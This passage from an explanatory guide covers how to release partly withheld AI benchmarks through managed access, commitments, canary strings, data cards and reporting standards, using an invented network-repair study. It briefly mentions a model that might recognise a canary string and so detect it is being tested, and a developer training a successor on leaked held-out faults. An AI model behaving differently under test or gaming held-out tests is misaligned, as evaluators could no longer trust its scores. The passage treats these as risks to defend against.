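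The team has published the new version's roughly 1,900 tasks and the software that runs them, so this version may age in the same way. The tasks on biological sequences would be easy to renew. A biologist wrote 20 templates for them, a program expanded each template into 20 variants, and checking functions score the answers. New sequences would give new variants, much as a new seed does in the network study. Experts would have to write new questions about scientific papers.

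The makers of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work, leave out explicitly hazardous material. They also issue dated versions, so readers can tell which questions a score refers to after the test has changed. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a language model's results on the test, the version of 24 July 2026 has 279 questions, 107 of which need no images. The report also covers the new Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, whose questions concern pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because of their potential use in weapons.

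Zhu and colleagues point out that WMDP tests hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security mainly through multiple-choice questions. An answer key for such a test reveals one correct option per question, whereas a level 3 answer in *BioDisclose* contains a whole procedure. Removing the hazard through design in these ways makes the later release decision easier. It also limits what can be concluded from the results, because a model that picks the right option may not be able to carry out the work, and one that avoids hazardous questions in the test may still answer them elsewhere.

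### What an approved checker can establish

Under managed access, an independent checker can establish only as much as the material she receives allows:

- With the anonymised outcomes and analysis scripts, she can recompute the published averages. Heldt and colleagues give this much to everyone.
- With the stored answers and the scoring script, she can rescore every answer and look for valid repairs that the script rejected.
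- With the archive and the salt, she can confirm that the generators match the commitment, rebuild the 400 instances, and search them for shortcuts like those in *EA-Graph*.
- With access to the models as well, she can run the test again and see whether the scores roughly match.

The scoring tests deserve her attention even when the arithmetic is right. When Heldt and colleagues replayed 41 checks from one of their tasks, seven of the checks accepted a version of the software that the team had deliberately broken. A separate check caught the broken version, but an outsider could not have found the weakness in those seven from the public tables of outcomes.

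Even if she receives everything, she can't rule out discarded generators or early leaks, for the reasons given in section 5. Readers also have to trust her, since they can't repeat her work. She should publish what she received, what she ran and what she couldn't check. The researchers may ask her to remove hazardous details, but they should not be able to block an unfavourable report.

Giving the held-out generators to more checkers makes it more likely that someone will notice a serious flaw, but also that someone will leak them. Suppose each checker has a 30% chance of noticing a given flaw. One checker will probably miss it, but five working independently have an 83% chance of catching it. Suppose also that each person with a copy has a 2% chance per year of leaking it, perhaps by accident. Over three years, the chance of a leak is about 6% with one copy and 26% with five. These rates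 are invented, but the researchers face the same trade-off at any realistic rates. They can ease it by having the checkers work on a computer controlled by the archive that stores the generators, so that nobody takes a copy home.

### Who decides, and what happens when the authors leave

Hsu and colleagues have the corresponding author handle requests. This is simple, but an author may prefer checkers who are friendly to the work, and the address may stop working when the author changes jobs. If that happens, other researchers could still use the public design to generate new programs and replicate the study, but nobody could check the original files. Zhu and colleagues specify what a request should contain but don't name anyone to decide on it.

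An organisation is more likely than a single author to still be around in ten years. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind Maple and colleagues' benchmark, keeps the complete evidence for each model. However, employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which develop models themselves, helped write the benchmark, and a member organisation did the only reported review of the attack code. An auditor with no stake in the consortium would be more convincing.

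A panel of three could decide on requests for the network study's filter-rule generator: one of the researchers, a network security specialist from another institution, and a staff member from the data archive that stores the material. The two outsiders could then overrule the researcher. The panel should answer within 30 days and judge the requester's purpose and security, not the conclusion she is likely to reach. It should give reasons for every refusal and publish the number of requests it receives and refuses each year. Zhu and colleagues propose sensible conditions to start from. Approved users may not pass the material on or use it to make a model more capable, and they may receive only the part they need.

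The data archive should hold the generators, the salt, the key *k* from section 5, the stored answers and the hazard reviews, so that it can open the commitment without the researchers' help. The release plan also needs a default in case all the researchers leave. Otherwise, honest checkers may lose access for good while a leaked copy remains available to anyone who finds it. A harmless generator the researchers are saving for a later test should become public on a fixed date. The filter-rule generator should stay under managed access, with the archive appointing new panel members.

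### What a canary string can do

Developers can search their training data for a canary string, the distinctive marker mentioned in section 3, and remove any file that contains it. Researchers can test whether a model has memorised the string, for instance by giving it the first half and asking for the rest. If the second half is 16 random hexadecimal digits, the chance of guessing it is about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹, so a model that completes the string was almost certainly trained on it.

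As *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out, filtering by canary string works only if developers know about the string and act on it, and it won't stop a developer who wants the test in the training data. A model that can't complete the string may still have trained on the file, because models don't memorise everything they see and someone may have deleted the string before posting the file online.

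Leech and colleagues recommend reusing the exact string from BIG-Bench, a large public benchmark, so that a developer can exclude many tests with one filter. Hsu and colleagues instead put a different string in each requester's copy so that they can trace a leak. A model that recites the BIG-Bench string has not necessarily seen the network study, and developers can't filter for a requester's string they don't know. The researchers can use both kinds of string, but must keep the requesters' strings secret, because a model could learn them from a published paper without ever seeing a generator.

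The generator should write the shared string into every file it produces for release, because a string that appears only in a comment in the generator's code won't be in the instances that other people generate and post. The researchers should leave the string out of the instances in the final evaluation, because a model that recognised it could detect that it was being tested.

Marking each requester's copy also interferes with the commitment, because a marked file does not match the published hash. The researchers could put the string in a separate file beside the sealed archive, but a leaker can leave that file out. It is better to let one checker verify an unmarked copy on the data archive's computer and to give everyone else marked copies. Two requesters who compare their copies can still find the marks and remove them.

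If a requester's string turns up online or in a model's answer, the researchers will know whose copy leaked, but not whether that person was careless or had it stolen. They can't get the copy back, so they should stop using that generator to test models on faults the models haven't practised. If it is the filter-rule generator, they should also warn the hospitals immediately. If the generator is harmless, they may as well publish it, since keeping it secret would then exclude only people who would have asked for it.

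## Writing the data card for a partly withheld benchmark

Once researchers have decided what to release, they need to tell people outside the project what the benchmark contains, which parts are withheld and how to request them. A data card puts this information in one document.

### From datasheets to machine-readable metadata

Gebru and colleagues modelled *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021) on the sheets that accompany electronic components. The makers of a dataset answer set questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who will maintain it. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna and colleagues, 2022) added short, structured summaries for readers with different needs, such as engineers and policy staff.

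Free text is hard to compare, especially when authors choose different headings. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading AI models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face. Usage information alone appeared under 97 labels. These documents describe models, but free-text data cards can easily have the same problem.

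*Croissant* (2024) cites both earlier forms and introduces a machine-readable format with fixed fields. A Croissant file accompanies the data without changing them, and lists the files, their structure and what each column means. MLCommons, which maintains the format, has added a responsible AI (RAI) extension that records how people created and processed a dataset (MLCommons, *Croissant RAI Specification*). Version 1.1 can also encode usage permissions and restrictions (MLCommons, 2026). A search program could use these to skip datasets that its user is not allowed to download, but a dishonest user can ignore the restrictions.

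### Describing what a generator could produce

A Croissant file describes existing files, which is enough for a fixed dataset. But anyone with a generator can make new instances, so the generator's card must also describe the range of instances it could produce. The 100 released files show only part of that range. If a generator uses some setting in 1% of its instances, the chance that none of the 100 files contains it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A new seed might then produce a kind of network that nobody has inspected, and perhaps one that the scoring script can't handle.

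The ranges in the code don't fully describe the benchmark, because the generator discards draws that fail its checks. Suppose it picks between 4 and 20 devices with equal probability, and the reference solver fails to solve half of the networks with 15 or more. These large networks make up 6/17, or 35%, of the draws but only 3/14, or 21%, of the instances that remain. The data card should give both figures so that readers know how much of the evidence comes from large networks.

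For a held-out generator, the researchers can publish ranges that don't reveal the fault, such as the number of devices, and seal the rest. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site by members of an international network of AI evaluators, gives similar advice for hazardous datasets. It recommends that evaluators who can't release a dataset share how they created and validated it, along with metadata and possibly synthetic examples. The weaker filter-rule generator from section 7, which contains only textbook patterns, could supply such examples.

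The post also suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers, who may need detailed findings to make their models safer. In the network study, the researchers should delay the developers' version for any generator they plan to use again, because a developer who learned exactly which held-out faults model A missed could train its successor on those faults.

### What NeurIPS requires

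NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has made this kind of metadata a condition of publication. In 2025 NeurIPS began requiring authors in its datasets track to use lasting public repositories and attach Croissant files. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, added the RAI fields to the requirement. The main rules for 2026 are:

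- **Hosting:** Authors should use Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face or OpenML. They may use another site if reviewers can reach the data.
- **Core fields:** The Croissant file must give the dataset's name, address, licence, files and structure.
- **RAI fields:** Authors describe limitations, biases, personal information, suitable uses, social impact and how they made the data. Social impact includes the risk of misuse. For synthetic data, they document the generator, or the seeds or prompts.
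- **Access:** Reviewers must be able to use the data and code at submission without asking the authors. Everything in an accepted paper's public contribution must be open by the final version.

The NeurIPS call for papers lists data generators among the contributions it welcomes, and authors whose main contribution is a generator must submit working code. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines exempt executable environments from dataset hosting, but synthetic datasets follow the same rules as any other dataset. The network study has both generators and a dataset, so its researchers would submit the code for the eight public generators and host their 800 instances with a Croissant file.

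The NeurIPS (2026) FAQ allows a private test set if the authors describe it in the paper, but the public part must be the main contribution. This is awkward for the network study, because its main result comes from the 400 held-out instances. The researchers would have to present the public generators as their contribution and the held-out result as a demonstration of how to use them.

Neither the call nor the FAQ has a specific rule for hazardous data. The FAQ allows gated access only when it is necessary for the public good, for example with sensitive medical data. Authors who use it for other reasons risk rejection without review. The access procedure must also be already established, open to a large section of the public, quick, and certain to last for many years. The FAQ's example is PhysioNet, a medical data archive that admits anyone who learns and accepts the rules for handling such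 data. The panel in section 7 probably wouldn't qualify, since it would be new and would judge each request separately. The researchers should therefore describe the filter-rule generator as private test material and leave it out of the dataset they submit.

### What STREAM asks of a results report

A data card describes the test, but readers also need to know how the researchers used it. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues (section 1), has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. The network study falls outside those fields, but McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to be fairly simple to extend to areas such as cybersecurity.

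| Group | Main requirements | In the network study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability and threat in question, the scores that would settle the matter, an example item with an answer | A public instance and its repair |
| Test construction and grading | Number and type of items, origin and quality of the answer key, grading method | 400 configurations, each with scripted checks |
| Elicitation | Model versions, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits | Three prompts, 40 tool calls |
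| Performance | Scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | Scores for each held-out generator and prompt |
| Baseline | Human scores, or a reason for omitting them and another comparison | Scores of network administrators |
| Interpretation | Conclusions, evidence that would have changed them, notable disagreements | The registered decision threshold |

Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one point. The information has to be in the report itself, so a company that cites a benchmark paper containing human scores but doesn't repeat those scores gets no credit for the baseline.

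A company loses no points for withholding sensitive details if it follows the procedure described in section 1. It can also redact an example item. In a model answer, McCaslin and colleagues black out the name of a pathogen and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see the number of steps, their approximate length and how difficult the question is compared with the others. The network study could hide the faulty rules in a similar way and still show how many rules the model had to read.

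*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard has 23 criteria if each pair of alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, is counted once. Of these, 16 were each met in full or in part by at least one report for at least one test. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

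The reports scored lower on individual tests than this combined figure suggests. Gemini's report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and Claude's at most 11 of 23. All three reports came out before STREAM, so nobody had yet asked the companies for this information in this form. The three graders had helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that others might score some items differently.

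One of their examples shows how an omitted detail can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when they had to pick a single correct answer. When the test's makers used their recommended format, in which models must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The two models may therefore have tied because the single-answer format was too easy to separate them. OpenAI named the format but didn't explain how it could affect the comparison.

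### What authors tend to leave out

The most detailed evidence about benchmark documentation comes from software. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examined 672 code benchmarks published between 2014 and 2025. They found that:

- 38.2% did not provide the prompts or similar information needed to repeat the evaluation;
- 19.3% had no licence, so users couldn't be sure what they were allowed to do;
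- 16.7% published logs of their results;
- 14.7% were not open at all, in some cases because the links had stopped working.

The figure for logs comes from the section on releases and implies that 83.3% published none, whereas the introduction gives 80.0%. A few passages also mention 572 benchmarks, probably a leftover from an earlier version. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but they show how easily numbers in documentation become inconsistent.

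Two people independently labelled each benchmark in the survey, and their agreement was good. But if they found no mention of a quality check, they recorded that the authors hadn't done one, so readers can't tell whether a check was skipped or done but not described. A blank field on a data card is ambiguous in the same way, so the researchers should write "not done" or "not known" instead.

*Evaluation Cards*, the proposed reporting format from section 4, finds similar gaps across 635 benchmarks of many kinds. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation fields filled in, and 96.5% of reported results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Programs gathered most of this information and may have missed some details that authors did publish. Even so, when a developer and an outside group both reported the same result, the developer gave none of these settings and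 the outside group gave 16.6% of them.

### A card for the network study

The invented card below shows the benchmark after the final evaluation. P1 to P8 are the public generators. H1 makes duplicate addresses and is now also public. H2 misorders filter rules and is under managed access, while H3 and H4 are still withheld for testing later models. The columns on the right show what any reader can check now, what readers can check only after the researchers release H2, H3 and H4, and what they must take on trust.

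**Toy Network Repair, card version 1.1, 2 March 2027**

| Field | Entry | Check now | Only after release | On trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and excluded uses | Compares models at repairing planted faults. Not evidence about real networks, or that a model lacks an ability. Not for training tools to attack networks. | Whether P1–P8 and H1 suit the purpose | Whether H2–H4 suit it | That users respect the exclusions |
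| Generator versions | All 12 at version 1.0 | Code of P1–P8 and H1 | Code of H2–H4 | That the authors discarded no others |
| Parameter ranges | 4–20 devices, 1–3 routers, one fault. 21% of instances have 15 or more devices (35% before rejections). Fault positions in H2–H4 sealed. | Ranges of P1–P8 and H1, with new seeds | Ranges of H2–H4 | Ranges of H2–H4 until then |
| Validity checks | Each instance fails before the reference repair and passes after it. 18% of draws rejected. | P1–P8 and H1 | H2–H4 | That the outside reviewer was thorough |
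| Public seeds | Root seed of P1–P8, key and beacon value for H1, and file hashes, all in the repository | Rebuild 900 instances | Rebuild the other 300 | That the root seed of P1–P8 was the first one drawn |
| Commitments | Hashes of all 12 generators, with timestamps and the beacon values that chose H1–H4 and completed their seed | Dates, random draw, H1's hash | Hashes of H2–H4 | That there was no rival set of commitments |
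| Known overlap | The solvers for P1–P8 repair 12 of the 400 held-out instances unchanged. H1's fault is in textbooks. | Solvers on H1 | Solvers on H2–H4 | What A and B saw in training |
| Exposure log | One outside reviewer read H1–H4. The providers of A and B received all 400 held-out instances, 12–19 January 2027. No known leak. | Saved copies of the providers' terms | Whether the logged prompts match the instances | That the log is complete |
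| Prompts, logs and licence | Prompts, settings and rehearsal logs public. Logs that quote H2–H4 restricted. Open licence for public files. | Public prompts, logs and licence | Scores from the restricted answers | That providers ran the versions they named |
| Hazard review | Three outsiders, February 2027. H1 negligible, H3 and H4 low. H2 restricted because its patterns could help an intruder. | Reasons for H1's rating | Ratings of H2–H4 | That the reviewers saw everything relevant |
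| Release | H1 public today. H2 by application, with a review by 2 March 2028. H3 and H4 public on 1 October 2028. | H1 | Whether the promised files are complete | That the authors keep to the dates |
| Contact and successor | Project mailbox, then the data archive, which holds all the material | Whether both reply | Whether the archive kept every file | That the archive lasts |
| Corrections | Instance 57 of P5 contains an expired certificate, a second fault. File kept and marked as faulty. | Rebuild the instance | Errors in H2–H4 | That the authors report errors they know of |

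The 18% figure for rejected draws follows from the earlier example, since half of 6/17 is 3/17. Readers can use connections like this to spot outdated entries.

The entry for H2 leaves out the hospitals' names because they would show an intruder where to look. A checker with managed access can test most of H2's entries before the public can.

The researchers can copy much of this card into the Croissant file. The purpose goes under use cases, the excluded uses under limitations, the hazard review under social impact, and the seeds under the record of how the data were made. NeurIPS's list of minimum fields has no separate field for commitments, an exposure log or a successor, so the file should link to the full card.

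Until the final evaluation, the card should leave the held-out faults unnamed and give only the commitments and planned release dates. The researchers should keep every version, because a reader who sees only the latest can't tell whether a release date has changed.

### Replacing "available on request"

The weakest entry on many cards concerns the restricted files:

> The held-out generators are available on reasonable request.

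A reader doesn't know whom to ask, what counts as reasonable, how long an answer will take or which files she would get. The author can refuse without giving a reason, or simply not reply. A usable entry for H2 answers these questions:

> Applicants must tell the data archive their purpose, their institution and how they will protect the material. A panel of three, two of them from outside the project, will answer within 30 days and give reasons for any refusal. Approved checkers work on the archive's computer with the H2 code, its salt and key, the stored answers and the scoring script. They may publish their findings, but not the fault patterns. The panel will review these restrictions by 2 March 2028. Of the four requests received so far, three were approved and one was refused.

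The last sentence matters most after a few years. If the panel has refused 19 of 20 requests, "managed access" is a generous description.

### What a card can't do if nobody verifies it

A false card can pass every automated check. The NeurIPS validator tests whether a Croissant file is correctly formatted, contains all the required RAI fields and lets a program load the records within a reasonable time. If the researchers enter "no known risks" under social impact, the file passes as easily as one with a careful hazard review.

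Scoring the documentation has the same limit, because a high score shows only that the developer covered the expected topics. Mamirov and colleagues used an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total, so anyone could afford to repeat the exercise for each new release. But McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy STREAM even if the evaluation it describes is badly flawed.

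Someone outside the team should therefore check the card. She can rebuild the 900 instances, open H1's commitment, try the links and write to both contacts, then record the date and outcome beside each entry. She should test every entry that can be checked now, because if two of the 13 entries are wrong and she tests only three at random, she has a 58% chance of missing both. She should repeat the checks periodically, because links break and archives close.

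Even she can't rule out a leak, as section 7 noted, so an honest entry of "no known leak" in the exposure log can still be wrong.
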